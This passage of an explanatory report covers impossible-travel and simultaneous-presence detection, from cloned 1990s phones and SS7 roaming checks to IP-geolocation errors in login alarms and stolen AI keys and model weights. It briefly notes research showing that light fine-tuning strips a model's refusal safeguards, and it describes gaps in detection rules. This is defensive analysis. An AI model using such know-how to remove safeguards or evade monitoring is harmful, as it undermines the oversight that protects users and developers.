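# Detecting stolen AI credentials and copied model weights by impossible travel and simultaneous presence

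## What do impossible-travel and simultaneous-presence tests check?

Impossible travel means two uses of one identity that are too far apart in space and too close in time for one person or device to have made both. *Adaptive Fraud Detection* (Fawcett and Provost, 1997) gives the example of a mobile phone account used for a call from New York and, 20 minutes later, a call from Los Angeles. The cities are about 3,940 km apart, so a single caller would have had to travel at about 11,800 km/h, more than ten times the speed of an airliner. Fawcett and Provost concluded that two people were probably using the account.

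Simultaneous presence, also called a collision, is closely related to impossible travel. It occurs when two uses of one identity overlap in time although only one user should exist. Phone companies looked for both to find cloned phones, and login systems now look for them to find stolen passwords.

Companies that sell access to AI models face similar thefts. A thief may copy the secret string that a customer's program sends with its requests, take over a customer's account, or copy the model itself. The old tests may not carry over, because an AI company deliberately runs many copies of one model in many places, and its customers often do the same with their own programs.

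### The speed calculation

The calculation behind impossible travel is called a velocity check. It needs two uses of an identity, each with a place and a time. Let d be the great-circle distance between the places (the shortest route over the Earth's surface) and t the time between the uses. The alarm goes off if

d / t > v_max

where v_max is a speed limit that the operator of the test chooses. The usual way to get d from two latitudes φ₁ and φ₂ and two longitudes λ₁ and λ₂ is the haversine formula,

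d = 2R · arcsin √[ sin²((φ₂ − φ₁)/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²((λ₂ − λ₁)/2) ]

with R, the Earth's radius, at about 6,371 km.

Most operators set the limit near the speed of a passenger jet. *Trackly* (2026), a design for software that watches how people use web services, sets it at 1,000 km/h because commercial jets fly at about 800 to 950 km/h. Datadog, a monitoring company, uses the same limit in its rule for Microsoft mailboxes and ignores logins 500 km apart or less. *Microsoft Entra ID Impossible Travel Sign-in*, a rule from the security company Elastic, starts at 800 km/h and 500 km, and covers only sign-ins within the same 90 minutes. The choice of limits makes no difference for New York and Los Angeles, but two logins an hour and 900 km apart would trigger an alarm under Elastic's limits and not under Datadog's.

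The inequality can also be written as d > v_max · t, where the right-hand side is the radius of a circle around the last known use. Every place outside the circle is out of reach. With a limit of 1,000 km/h, the radius is about 333 km after 20 minutes, so a thief in the next town would not set off the alarm. After 20 hours it is 20,000 km, about the greatest distance between two points on Earth, so no pair of places can set off the alarm. The test therefore works best when the identity is used often and the thief is far away.

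The circle shrinks as t shrinks. In a collision, t is zero and the circle is a single point, so no finite speed would get anyone from there to another place. Calls and login sessions last a while, so for them t runs from the end of one use to the start of the next, and any overlap counts as zero. Software that computes d / t needs a separate rule for collisions because it can't divide by zero. Elastic's query leaves the speed empty when the gap comes to zero minutes, then keeps only the pairs with a speed of 800 km/h or more, so it would miss two sign-ins a few seconds apart on different continents.

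A simultaneous-presence test can work without location data. Fawcett and Provost describe collision detection as a search for calls on one account that overlap in time, wherever the callers are. This search can catch two overlapping calls from the same street, which a velocity check would miss because the distance between them is effectively zero. It depends entirely on the assumption that the account has one user.

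The right speed limit also depends on what carries the identity. In a wireless sensor network, many small devices report measurements by radio, and an attacker may capture one device and plant copies of it. If the devices stay in place, the limit is effectively zero, so one identity in two places is evidence of copying. For devices that move, *Replication Attack Mitigations for Static and Mobile WSN* (2011) proposes a velocity check, in which a central station computes a device's speed from every two consecutive reports of its position. A speed above the system's maximum makes it very likely that at least two devices share the identity.

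### Four conditions

A speed of 11,800 km/h does not by itself show a theft. The inference from "too fast" to "someone has copied this identity" rests on four conditions:

1. The identity should have only one user at a time.
2. One observer sees both uses.
3. The recorded places and times are right.
4. Legitimate exceptions are few, or the observer knows them.

People who design these tests usually state the single-user condition outright. Fawcett and Provost note that the phone company licenses each pair of identifying numbers to one customer. Elastic writes that "legitimate users authenticate from one location at a time". If the condition is false, for example because a family shares a password, the test correctly detects two users but still raises a false alarm, because there was no theft.

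Sensor networks show most clearly why these tests need a common observer, because they may not have a natural one. *Resilient networking in wireless sensor networks* (2010) describes a centralised arrangement in which every device sends a base station its location and a list of its neighbours, and the base station checks that no device is in two places at once. This check stops working if the base station fails. Parno, Perrig and Gligor proposed spreading the work across the network by having some devices act as witnesses. Each witness receives location claims from certain other devices, and if it holds two conflicting claims for one identity, it can circulate them as proof. *A Survey on Wireless Sensor Network Security* (2010) says that a protocol of this kind catches every duplicate claim if the broadcasts reach all devices. Otherwise, the two claims may reach different witnesses that never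 compare them. Two login services that keep separate logs can miss conflicting logins for the same reason.

The tests also need two uses to compare. Fawcett and Provost point out that subscribers who rarely phone will rarely make calls that conflict with a thief's, however much the thief phones.

Location data is less reliable than it looks because a login service usually infers a person's location from their IP address. This number identifies a connection on the internet, and the service looks it up in a database of locations. If the traffic comes through a *proxy*, a machine that passes on someone else's traffic, the service gets the proxy's address instead of the sender's. A VPN has the same effect because it sends a user's traffic through a distant server. Elastic warns that mobile carriers can also make locations misleading, because some of them route customers' traffic through a hub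 in another country.

Short gaps magnify such errors. If a database places an address 500 km from its true position, a person who has not moved will appear to travel at 3,000 km/h over a ten-minute gap. Elastic's and Datadog's rules filter out some of these errors by requiring a minimum distance. *Replication Attack Mitigations* instead has the base station wait for more evidence. Each computed speed moves a running score towards an upper or a lower limit, and the station decides only when the score crosses one of them.

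The exceptions remain, such as employees who use a company VPN or whose desktop runs in a data centre. Microsoft's related "atypical travel" test discards pairs that stem from VPNs or from places that other people in the same organisation regularly use. But a thief can use an exception to avoid detection. Elastic therefore advises its customers to exempt only the cloud network that their staff use and to keep the alarm for all others, since attackers rent servers there.

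### Credentials, weights and copies

In everyday use, a *credential* is data that proves an identity to a service, such as a password. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it more narrowly in its *Glossary* as a record that ties an identity to the thing a person uses to log in. An *API key* is a secret string that a program sends as its credential with each request, so that the service can identify and bill the customer. A *session token* is a secret that a service issues after a login to keep the user logged in. Browser cookies are the most common way to do this, according to NIST's *Session Management*.

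Most such secrets work for anyone who has them. *RFC 6750*, an internet standard (Jones and Hardt, 2012), calls this type of secret a bearer token, which any holder can use in any way that any other holder can. An ordinary API key also has this property. NIST mentions newer schemes in which the user's device proves that it holds a secret without revealing it, which makes the secret harder to steal.

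When a thief copies a bearer token, the owner still has the original and keeps working as usual. Activity from both then appears under the owner's name, which Fawcett and Provost call superimposition fraud. Both tests can detect the theft if the thief's activity contradicts the owner's.

A model's *weights* are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights file and suitable hardware can run the model. California's law on large AI developers, reproduced in the policy database AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), defines weights in much the same way. It requires developers to report the removal of weights by an unauthorised party as a "critical safety incident", but only if the removal results in death or injury.

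An *instance* is one running copy of a model or program. A *replica* is an instance that the operator has started on purpose, to share the load or to take over after a failure. A *clone* is an unauthorised duplicate, whether of an instance, a credential or a device, that presents the same identity as the original. Replicas and clones can be identical down to the last bit. They differ in whether the operator meant them to exist, which the file does not record.

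A velocity check covers only where and when activity occurs, not what software a machine is running. One way to get that information is *attestation*, a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running. In the scheme described in the Internet Engineering Task Force's *RFC 9334*, a machine produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks the evidence against a policy, and a third party uses the result to decide whether to trust the machine.

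### Stolen access and stolen weights

Someone who steals an API key or takes over an account has stolen access to a model that stays on the company's machines. Every request passes through the company's systems, and the company can cut the thief off by cancelling the key. Access can also leak without a stolen key. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, a group of outsiders reached Anthropic's model Mythos in April 2026, reportedly by guessing where it was located.

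Someone who copies the weights has the model itself and no longer needs the company. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in the memory of rented machines, says a competitor can then reuse the model, train it further or sell access to it at almost no extra cost. The thief can also remove its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites research in which a small amount of further training removed these safeguards and left the model's abilities intact. A user who only has access may occasionally trick the model into giving a forbidden answer, but cannot make an unrestricted copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a theft that nobody noticed would not have been documented.

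In *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) discuss models on devices such as drones and medical sensors, where developers sometimes lock a model to one device's hardware. They distinguish an attacker who copies the locked file, one who recovers usable weights, and one who just keeps querying the device. They also list a surrogate, a new model that mimics the original, among the things an attacker may take. Its weights differ from the original's, so a search for copies of the file would not find it.

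For stolen access, the common observer is the one condition that holds almost by definition, because a thief must present a stolen key to the service to use it. The single-user condition is in doubt, more so for keys than for people's accounts. A person's account normally has one owner, although *Detecting and Remediating Impossible Travel* (assafyatziv, 2022), a Microsoft blog post, observes that employees now make several connections at practically the same time. An API key may serve many programs, and *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organisations run their AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) on shared API keys.

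It is also doubtful that the locations and exceptions used in tests of user logins suit API keys. Elastic's rule excludes the automatic requests that renew a user's login in the background, because they regularly come from cloud regions unrelated to the user's location. All API key traffic is automatic, and much of it comes from the cloud.

With stolen weights, the common-observer condition is most in doubt. A thief can run the file on private hardware and send the original owner nothing, which leaves the owner no second use to compare. The single-user condition fails even before any theft. *CloakLM* notes that companies serve models from rented hardware, shared data centres and sites around the world, and for Otsuka and colleagues, two deployments of the same weights have the same identity at the level of the model. It is therefore normal for one model to run in many places at once. Each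 of the company's own replicas is a legitimate exception, so the fourth condition depends on how well the company knows its replicas.

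## How did phone networks catch cloned phones, and how well did it work?

The phone networks of the 1990s came much closer to meeting the four conditions than AI services do. An account normally had one user with one phone, and the phone company recorded the time and place of every call. Even so, in a trial on New York call records, collision and velocity tests caught only about a tenth of the days on which thieves used cloned phones. Other methods were mainly responsible for ending the problem.

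### How a clone ran up its victim's bill

An analogue mobile phone identified itself by its Mobile Identification Number, which was the customer's phone number, and its Electronic Serial Number, which was assigned at the factory. Fawcett and Provost explain that phones periodically broadcast both numbers unencrypted while switched on, and that fairly cheap equipment could pick them up. A thief then programmed the pair into a second phone. Because the pair worked much like a bearer token, the network could not tell the two phones apart and billed the clone's calls to the victim.

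Stolen pairs sold for $5 to $50 on the streets of large US cities, according to an industry figure quoted in *Combining Data Mining and Machine Learning for Effective User Profiling* (Fawcett and Provost, 1996). Buyers got free calls that nobody could trace to them. Victims often learned of the theft from their next bill. The phone company cancelled the charges, but it still had to pay other companies for calls the clone had made on their networks. The victim also needed a new phone number, according to FindLaw's *Cellular Fraud*.

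Estimates of the losses vary widely. FindLaw puts losses from all cellular fraud at more than $650 million a year and names cloning as the main cause. In RCR Wireless' *Fraud more difficult to detect as industry advances*, an official of the US industry association CTIA estimates cloning losses at up to $300 million a year.

Some clones were legitimate. Gregson (1998) reports in *FRAUD SHOWS FIRST DECLINE* that small shops copied phones for customers who wanted a second handset on the same number. Congress let the telecoms regulator decide whether this could continue. Such a pair could set off false alarms, as a shared password could.

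### The New York experiment

Fawcett and Provost, who worked for the research arm of the phone company NYNEX, tested several detectors on four months of call records from the New York City area, where fraud was common. They counted a call as fraudulent if the company had refunded it. These labels were rough, because the customer and the company usually agreed on a range of dates instead of going through every call. To reduce errors, the researchers discarded refunded calls to numbers that the customer had also phoned at other times. They also waited two weeks before collecting the data, so that recent fraud had time to be discovered.

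They worked with account-days, each made up of all the calls on one account in one day. They counted a day as fraudulent if it had at least five minutes of fraudulent calls, and they dropped days with one to four minutes. They chose about 3,600 accounts that each began with at least 30 fraud-free days, and used those days to learn each customer's habits. They then drew 10,000 account-days for training and 5,000 for testing from the later days, with fraud on 20% of the days in each set. They ran each detector ten times on randomly chosen accounts.

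A false alarm cost an estimated $5 of a fraud analyst's time, and a missed fraud cost 40 cents for every minute the thief talked that day. Under these assumptions, raising an alarm on every account every day would cost $20,000, because 4,000 of the 5,000 days were free of fraud. Never raising an alarm would be correct on 80% of days and cost $18,111, which implies that thieves talked for about 45 minutes on an average fraud day.

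| Detector | Days classified correctly | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every day | 20% | $20,000 |
| No alarms | 80% | $18,111 |
| Collision and velocity tests | 82% | $17,578 |
| Jump in total usage | 88% | $6,938 |
| Best single learned rule | 89% | $7,940 |
| Thirteen hand-built methods together | 90% | $6,557 |
| Learned profile detector (DC-1) | 92% | $5,403 |
| DC-1 plus the hand-built methods | 92% | $5,078 |

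The collision and velocity tests did barely better than raising no alarms. They classified two percentage points more account-days correctly, or 100 out of 5,000. Since they raised few false alarms, they must have caught roughly 100 of the 1,000 fraud days. They saved $533, or 3%, which is less than the variation in cost between runs.

DC-1 looked for changes in a customer's behaviour instead of contradictions between calls. A program first compared the fraudulent and legitimate calls within each account and wrote rules to distinguish them. Under one rule, a night call from the Bronx on a particular account had an 89% chance of being fraudulent. The researchers kept 99 rules that together covered the accounts, and turned each into two monitors. Each monitor measured how far a day's calls departed from the customer's behaviour in the first 30 days, because night calls from the Bronx are normal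 for someone who lives there. The final detector used eleven of these monitors, added up their weighted outputs and raised an alarm if the total passed a threshold.

Much simpler detectors also beat the collision and velocity tests. The best single rule flagged evening calls on accounts that did not usually have them. A detector that flagged only jumps in usage cut the cost by more than half, although Fawcett and Provost warn that its false alarms would affect the company's best customers.

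### Why the tests missed most of the fraud

Fawcett and Provost found that nearly all the errors of the collision and velocity tests were missed fraud. Alarms were usually right, but many days with fraud had no overlapping calls or impossible journeys.

They give an invented example of how this can happen. The customer phones from the New York area, mostly during working hours, and the thief phones from Boston, about 320 km away, late in the evening or at night. Any call by the customer is more than nine hours apart from any call by the thief. A traveller could cover the distance in that time at about 35 km/h, so neither test would raise an alarm. A fraud analyst would quickly notice the unfamiliar city, the odd hours and the very short calls.

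A rough calculation shows how little the collision test protects customers who rarely phone. Suppose a thief makes 15 three-minute calls at random times over a 16-hour day, which adds up to the 45 minutes implied by the cost figures. A three-minute call by the customer overlaps with a particular call by the thief if the two start within three minutes of each other. That is a window of six minutes out of 960, so the expected number of overlaps is

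n × 15 × 6 / 960 ≈ 0.094n

where n is the number of calls the customer makes. With one call, the chance of at least one overlap is about 9%. With ten calls it is about 61%. The velocity check adds little if the thief is in the same city. Profiling has the opposite strength, because a burst of calls stands out most on a quiet account. Fawcett and Provost therefore recommend it as a complement to the other two tests.

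Counting account-days may make the tests look worse than they were in practice, because a company needs only one alarm to shut down a clone. If each day of fraud had an independent 10% chance of raising an alarm, the company would have about a 65% chance of catching the clone within ten days. But the days are not independent. A customer who makes few calls one day will probably make few the next, so some clones could go undetected for weeks.

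False alarms were a bigger problem at first. In 1996 Fawcett and Provost suspected that collisions and impossible speeds were more common among legitimate calls than people believed. They later inspected the false alarms by hand and found faults in the timing. Sometimes a call dropped and the phone quickly reconnected through a neighbouring cell (the area served by another radio mast) whose clock disagreed with the first cell's. If the first clock ran 40 seconds fast, for example, a call that ended ten seconds before the next one began would appear to overlap it by 30 seconds. They changed the tests to catch such cases, and the table shows results for the improved version.

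A British trial also suggests that profiling and overlap tests catch partly different cases. In *Detecting Cellular Fraud Using Adaptive Prototypes*, Burge and Shawe-Taylor ran a profile detector on analogue accounts that had lost service after overlapping calls. It flagged 75% of these accounts, missed the rest, and wrongly flagged 4% of legitimate ones. The trial could not show how many clones the overlap test had missed, because every fraudulent account in it came from that test.

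### Radio fingerprints and secret keys

Phone companies also tried to stop clones before a call went through. Many asked customers to enter a PIN, but phones broadcast the PIN unencrypted too, so a thief with better equipment could copy it along with the other numbers.

Radio fingerprinting relied on small differences between transmitters from the same production line. According to Urgent Communications' *Fight cellular cloning with a fraud control system*, the equipment measured how quickly and evenly a phone's signal reached full power at the start of a call, and how its frequency settled. A computer compared the result with the record for that serial number and disconnected the call if they differed greatly. The process took a fraction of a second and required nothing from the customer. The article says that one system, PhonePrint, reduced fraud by as much as 85% where companies used it.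 That is a best case, and the article relies heavily on statements from a phone company and the system's manufacturer.

Authentication removed the underlying weakness. The phone and the network share a secret key that the phone never transmits. The network sends a random number, the phone uses the key to compute an answer, and the network checks it. An eavesdropper who records the exchange cannot reuse the answer, because the network sends a different number next time. But both the phone and the network's switches had to support the method. Fawcett and Provost reported in 1997 that about 30 million phones in use in the United States did not support it, so companies still needed to look for fraud in their call records.

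The industry gave authentication the most credit early on. RCR Wireless' *WITH HELP OF AUTHENTICATION, WIRELESS FRAUD IS ON THE DECLINE* (1997) reports that participants at an industry conference considered it the easiest and cheapest remedy. AT&T had introduced it in 105 of its cellular markets and fingerprinting in four others. CTIA's *Cellular Telephone Industry Response* credits both technologies with preventing cloning. Gregson reports that by November 1998, CTIA was crediting an "arsenal of containment tools" that also included PINs, prepaid cards, checks on roaming customers and profiling software. The list doesn't name collision and velocity tests, but the profiling software may have included them, as the hand-built detector in New York did.

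Reported losses from all wireless fraud fell from more than $800 million in 1996, or 4% of revenue, to about $150 million in 1998, according to CTIA figures in *IS WIRELESS FRAUD ON THE DECLINE?* (Gregson, 1999). Only half of the 1998 losses came from technical fraud such as cloning. The rest came from people who signed up under false identities or with no intention of paying.

These totals are uncertain. The head of fraud prevention at the phone company AirTouch expected losses of $450 million for 1998, and other specialists told Gregson that companies were recording some fraud as unpaid bills. Falling call prices also reduced the recorded value of each stolen minute. The totals cannot be used to separate the effects of authentication and fingerprinting, because companies introduced both in the same years. Digital networks were also spreading, and a 1998 law made it easier to prosecute people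 who traded in stolen numbers.

Some of the fraud moved elsewhere. A security manager at a small company in Georgia told RCR Wireless that protection in the large markets had pushed criminals into smaller, unprotected ones. Clones also remained a problem in areas served by other companies, where the victim's own company took longer to notice them.

### The velocity check on roaming messages

Operators now use velocity checks on roaming customers, mainly to catch false location updates rather than cloned phones. When a phone connects to a foreign network, that network sends the home network a location update. The home network records the phone's new location and directs calls and texts there. An attacker with access to the signalling system that carries these updates can send a false one. If the home network accepts it, the attacker receives the victim's calls and texts without having to clone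 the phone.

A firewall can reject many false messages because they come from networks that shouldn't be sending them. It can't reject every location update from abroad, because customers travel. The 2018 presentation *Vulnerabilities, Potential Risks and Recommendations*, hosted by the UN's telecoms agency, the ITU, therefore recommends checking whether the journey is plausible. It contrasts updates from two foreign networks an hour apart with updates from the same two networks a minute apart.

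Oracle's *Velocity Check* describes how the company's signalling software does this for a customer whose last location is on record:

1. The software reads the customer's identifying number and the address of the new network from the update.
2. It looks up the last network that registered the customer and the time of that record. If its own database has no record, it asks the home network's register for the last network and the age of the location.
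3. If the network has not changed, the check ends.
4. If the network has changed, the software works out both countries from the network addresses. It lets the update through if the new country is on a list of the old country's neighbours.
5. Otherwise, it calculates the distance between the countries from a table with a latitude and longitude for each, and divides this by a travel speed that the operator has set. The result is the shortest believable travel time.
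6. If more time than that has passed since the last record, the software forwards the update and saves the new location. If not, the update fails, and the operator's settings determine the response.

For two countries 6,000 km apart and a speed of 1,000 km/h, an update less than six hours after the last record would fail.

The list of neighbouring countries prevents false alarms at borders, where a traveller may change countries in minutes even though the reference points in the table are hundreds of kilometres apart. However, it also means that a false update that appears to come from a neighbouring country passes the speed check, however fast the implied journey.

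Old records cause further errors. A phone that stays in one place reports its location only at intervals, which the network sets with a timer. Oracle warns of false alarms if this interval is longer than the travel time between two networks, because the recorded age of the location may be wrong. If the recorded age is too low, a real journey looks too fast. An old record can also hide an attack. If a phone at home last reported five hours ago, a false update from 4,000 km away looks plausible, because a flight at 1,000 km/h would cover that distance in four hours.

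Oracle's description gives no miss or false-alarm rates. Oracle's *What's New in This Guide* (2025) shows that the company was still revising the check in December 2024, and mentions a test mode and a learning mode. AdaptiveMobile (2019), which sells security for phone networks, reported that operators struggled to pick out the real attacks from the suspicious activity they detected, and that attackers were adapting to the industry's rules. The threat is still serious, as Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, describes commercial surveillance products that exploit weaknesses in SS7, the signalling system used in 3G roaming.

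### Can a SIM card still be cloned?

A SIM card can still be cloned, but listening to the radio signal is no longer enough. *Mind the SIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the card holds a subscriber number and a secret key, and proves its identity by answering a random challenge. A working clone needs the key, which a thief must get from the card or the phone company.

In April 2025, attackers did get such keys from SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator. Lee and colleagues report that malware on the server that manages customer identities exposed the authentication keys and about 27 million subscriber numbers. Replacing the SIM card was the most thorough remedy because it made the stolen data useless, but supplying enough cards took months.

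In the meantime, SK Telecom relied partly on a location test. For example, according to Jie (2025) in *What SK Telecom USIM leak means for you*, if a customer was in Seoul and someone tried to log in with their number from Busan, at the other end of the country, the company's fraud detection system would block the attempt. Jie also says that only one line per phone number can be on the network at a time. A clone and the original would therefore compete for one connection, so the company would be more likely to find sudden changes of location than overlapping calls.

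SK Telecom also used defences that do not depend on location. One service tied each SIM to a particular phone, so that a copy would not work in another. In May the company upgraded its fraud detection to compare several characteristics of the SIM with information about the phone, according to its announcement *불법복제 등 해킹 피해 차단하는 ‘고객 안심 패키지’ 마련* (2025). In the same announcement, the company said it knew of no harm to customers from cloning in the month after the breach. This is weak evidence that the defences worked, because it is not publicly known whether the attackers tried to make clones. The Asia Business Daily's *SKT* reports that investigators also found about 290,000 phone serial numbers on infected servers and could not rule out a leak before the period covered by the surviving logs.

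Keys can also leak from the card. An eSIM is a software SIM that the customer downloads to a chip in the phone. In 2025 the research lab Security Explorations broke into one such chip, made by Kigen. The lab's *eSIM security* describes how it extracted the private key that identified the chip and used that key to download eSIMs from several operators in readable form, including their secret keys. The lab then altered one of the eSIMs and ran it on another chip, and it says operators cannot detect such changes. In a further test, described in SC Media's *eSIM cloning flaw exposes mobile ID vulnerabilities*, the lab put the same Orange Poland eSIM on two devices and intercepted calls and texts without alerting the user.

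When Security Explorations demonstrated the attack, it had physical access to the chip and knew the keys for installing software on it, although it believes an attack over the air is possible. It tested only eSIMs it had bought, and says an attacker should not be able to download one that another customer has already downloaded. Kigen told The Hacker News (*eSIM Vulnerability*, 2025) that the flaw affected only a variant meant for testing devices, and that customers had confirmed the update. Security Explorations disputes this because it found the same underlying software flaws in a card from a shop that had told the lab its cards were unaffected.

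## How do login systems use the test, and how often is it wrong?

A login service usually has only an IP address, so it must estimate the user's location before it can calculate a travel speed, whereas a phone network records which mast carried a call. Providers have added so many exceptions to the calculation that it is now one signal among several. No major provider appears to publish how often its travel alarms are wrong, but most are probably false because thieves make only a tiny share of logins.

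### From an IP address to an alarm

Companies such as MaxMind and IPinfo sell databases that give one location for each range of IP addresses. *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* (Marques and Gasser, 2026) explains that these companies combine registration records, routing data and the time signals take to reach an address. They also use geofeeds, which are files where network operators list the locations of their own address ranges. The resulting coordinates are less precise than they look. *Proximity Features* (2026) reports that in Airbnb's data they typically mark a city centre, and that about 15% of addresses map to different coordinates on different days because internet providers reassign them.

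*Trackly* applies the velocity check to the user's last session and the new one, and counts the time from the last logout to the new login. If the sessions overlap, this time is negative and so is the speed, so the published rule would miss a collision. A speed above 1,000 km/h adds 0.4 to a risk score, and other signs add points too:

| Sign | Points |
|---|---|
| Impossible travel | 0.4 |
| New device or browser | 0.3 |
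| More than three accounts on one IP address in a short time | 0.3 |
| New country | 0.2 |
| More than 50 actions in under a minute | 0.2 |
| VPN or proxy | 0.1 |
| Unusual login time | 0.1 |

A score of 0.3 triggers an alert, and a score of 0.5 marks the session as high-risk. A thief who logs in from a new country on a new laptop, too soon after the owner did, scores 0.9. But an honest customer who turns on a VPN whose server is in a new country scores 0.7, which also marks the session as high-risk.

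Microsoft treats VPNs in the opposite way, as a reason to ignore a journey. Entra ID, its login service for organisations, gets impossible-travel alarms from a monitoring product called Defender for Cloud Apps. Microsoft's *Create Defender for Cloud Apps anomaly detection policies* and the 2022 blog post by assafyatziv together describe roughly these steps:

1. The software ignores failed logins and non-interactive logins, which programs make in the background for the user.
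2. It groups the remaining activity into visits. A visit covers one session in one country and records details such as the browser and the internet provider. Addresses that belong to VPN services or cloud providers do not count as visits, because they do not show where the user is.
3. It compares each new visit with those of the last few days and looks for pairs too close in time for the journey. Pairs in the same country or in neighbouring countries never raise an alarm.
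4. It drops a pair if the two visits are similar enough, for example because they involve the same browser.
5. It classifies each remaining visit as normal or suspicious. For this it uses the person's past locations, devices and activities, and checks whether the device is registered and whether the user passed multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of the password). It raises an alarm if either visit is suspicious.

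In June 2025, Microsoft began moving its detection policies to a model that adapts automatically, so the details may have changed. The current documentation still describes three sensitivity levels that administrators can choose from. At the low and medium levels, the software suppresses alarms from places where the user often works. At the low level, it also suppresses activity that is common across the organisation. At the high level, it applies only the built-in exceptions. The software needs seven days to learn a new user's habits.

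These choices leave large gaps. Since the software compares countries, logins to one account from New York and Los Angeles 20 minutes apart would not raise an alarm. Microsoft also runs both of Entra's travel tests offline, after the login, so the thief is already in the account when the alarm comes. Entra's test for "unfamiliar sign-in properties" runs during the login. It compares the IP address, location, device and browser with the user's history and does not need a second login. It also covers non-interactive logins, which matter because a thief with a stolen session token may never type a password.

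### How far off are the locations?

The best recent measurements come from *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026), which checked four databases against 37,302 observations from places with known coordinates in 175 countries. The observations came from schools and from measurement devices whose hosts had reported their position. The table gives the range across the four databases.

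| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median error, fixed connections | 3–16 km |
| Median error, mobile connections | 179–207 km |
| Errors above 100 km, Europe | 9–20% |
| Errors above 100 km, Americas | 8–22% |
| Errors above 100 km, Asia | 53–61% |
| Errors above 100 km, Africa | 66–72% |
| Wrong country | under 1% |

The errors are large mainly because a database gives one location for a whole range of addresses. About 70% of the mobile ranges covered places more than 100 km apart. The paid version of one database reduced the overall median error only from 19 to 17 km and did not improve the mobile figure.

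When a phone switches from home Wi-Fi to the mobile network, a location error of 190 km sets off an alarm under a limit of 1,000 km/h if the two logins are less than about 11 minutes apart. Elastic's minimum distance of 500 km would filter out this typical error but not the largest ones. MaxMind gives an accuracy radius with each location, but Nabi and colleagues found that 51% of observations lay outside it, so the software cannot rely on the radius to judge how uncertain a location is.

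Microsoft's country comparison avoids most of these errors. Even when a database gets the country wrong, it often lists a neighbouring one, such as France for an address in Germany, and Microsoft ignores neighbours. But two databases listed satellite connections in Fiji as being in the United States. Real logins are also probably harder to locate than the addresses in this study, because Nabi and colleagues removed addresses that appeared in several places, and those often belong to VPNs or shared mobile gateways.

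Marques and Gasser used a different method that can prove a location wrong. A signal cannot travel faster than light does in optical fibre, so a quick reply from an address rules out distant places. On one day in June 2026, between 2.3% and 10.6% of the locations for IPv4 addresses (the older, shorter kind) were impossible, depending on the database. For the newer IPv6 addresses, the range was 15.2% to 29.5%. These are minimum error rates because a slow reply rules out very little. However, many addresses belonged to routers and servers instead of people's devices. Without the routers, the IPv4 range fell to 1.1–3.1%. Both researchers work for IPinfo, whose database did best.

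### Where false alarms come from

Company VPNs can make one employee appear to be in two countries at once. assafyatziv describes a laptop at home that sends Office traffic directly to Microsoft but other traffic through a company VPN abroad. Blumira, a security company, describes a similar case in which an employee signs in to Microsoft 365 from home and again through a remote desktop at the office. Administrators can prevent many of these false alarms by registering the VPN's addresses, as Microsoft recommends. Consumer VPNs are harder to handle because their servers may not be in the country the provider advertises. In a browser experiment, *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) found that 48 of 221 VPN servers (21.7%) were in a different country from the one advertised.

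Mobile networks often connect many customers to the internet through one gateway. According to *Report from the IAB Workshop on IP Address Geolocation* (Iyengar, Livingood and Pauly, 2026), an IP geolocation database then locates the gateway rather than the customer, who may be in another region. Roaming makes the distance much larger, because a traveller's phone can use hotel Wi-Fi on one continent and, seconds later, a mobile connection routed through its home country on another.

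Privacy relays hide a user's address but try to preserve their approximate location. Apple's iCloud Private Relay sends traffic through two proxies: the first, run by Apple, estimates the user's location, and the second gives the user a new address assigned to a nearby place. Apple publishes these assignments, but some location databases do not follow them. *Internet Localization of Multi-Party Relay Users* (Flynn, Bronzino and Schmitt, 2023) compared three databases with Apple's list. For IPv4 addresses in the United States and France, two had median errors of less than 2 miles (about 3 km). The third had a median error of 1,479 miles (about 2,380 km) in Australia and 5,592 miles (about 9,000 km) in South Africa. A user there could set off an alarm just by turning on the relay. MaxMind estimated that such relays carried nearly 1.5% of traffic in late 2023, most of it through Apple's service.

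Databases also go out of date. Iyengar and colleagues report that when an Asian provider sells a block of addresses to a European one, some databases may continue to place the block in Asia for weeks or months. *WHEREIS* (2026) tested three databases on address blocks used outside the region where they were registered. The databases recognised between 7% and 92% of these blocks, depending on the database and the region. Some databases use the centre of a country when they have no better information, which is why millions of addresses were mapped to a farm in Kansas.

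Cloud-hosted apps cause false alarms when they act for a user from their own data centres. Mora (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Impossible Travel Activity*, complained that employees in the United States set off Defender's alarm when they opened a file in SharePoint and then used it in OneDrive, because the second connection came from Microsoft's addresses in Mexico. Security products can also cause false alarms. Portnox's *How to avoid impossible travel alerts in Entra ID* explains that a user who approves a login in Portnox's app may appear to connect from a distant place, because the approval reaches Entra through Portnox's servers. The remedy is again to mark the servers' addresses as trusted.

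In all these cases, one person appears to be in two places, but with payment cards, several people may also legitimately use one account. If a couple share an account, one can pay in Leeds while the other pays in Madrid. Iyengar and colleagues describe impossible travel as a standard trigger for alerts at financial institutions. The test suits purchases in shops, where the card has to be at the terminal. An online purchase needs only the card's details, and the recorded place may be the location of the shopper's internet connection or the merchant's office. A subscription can charge the card while its owner is on a plane. A bank could avoid many of these false alarms by tracking each card separately and comparing only purchases made in person, but it would then miss thieves who shop online.

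### What tests of these systems found

No published study gives a reliable false-alarm rate for travel tests on ordinary logins. *Trackly* reports a false positive rate of 2.25%, but this is probably the share of anomalies the software missed. The researchers inserted 2,000 anomalies into synthetic data, and the software found 1,955, leaving exactly the 45 that the paper counts as false positives. The software also caught 298 of 300 impossible journeys, which mainly shows that the formula works on data designed to fail the test.

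In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts*, Shah, Ho and colleagues (2020) started with 989 hijacked Microsoft accounts at 120 organisations and tried to separate the thief's logins from the owner's. They counted a login as the thief's, regardless of travel speed, if it came from a country that was new for that user, or from a new state or province on a new type of device.

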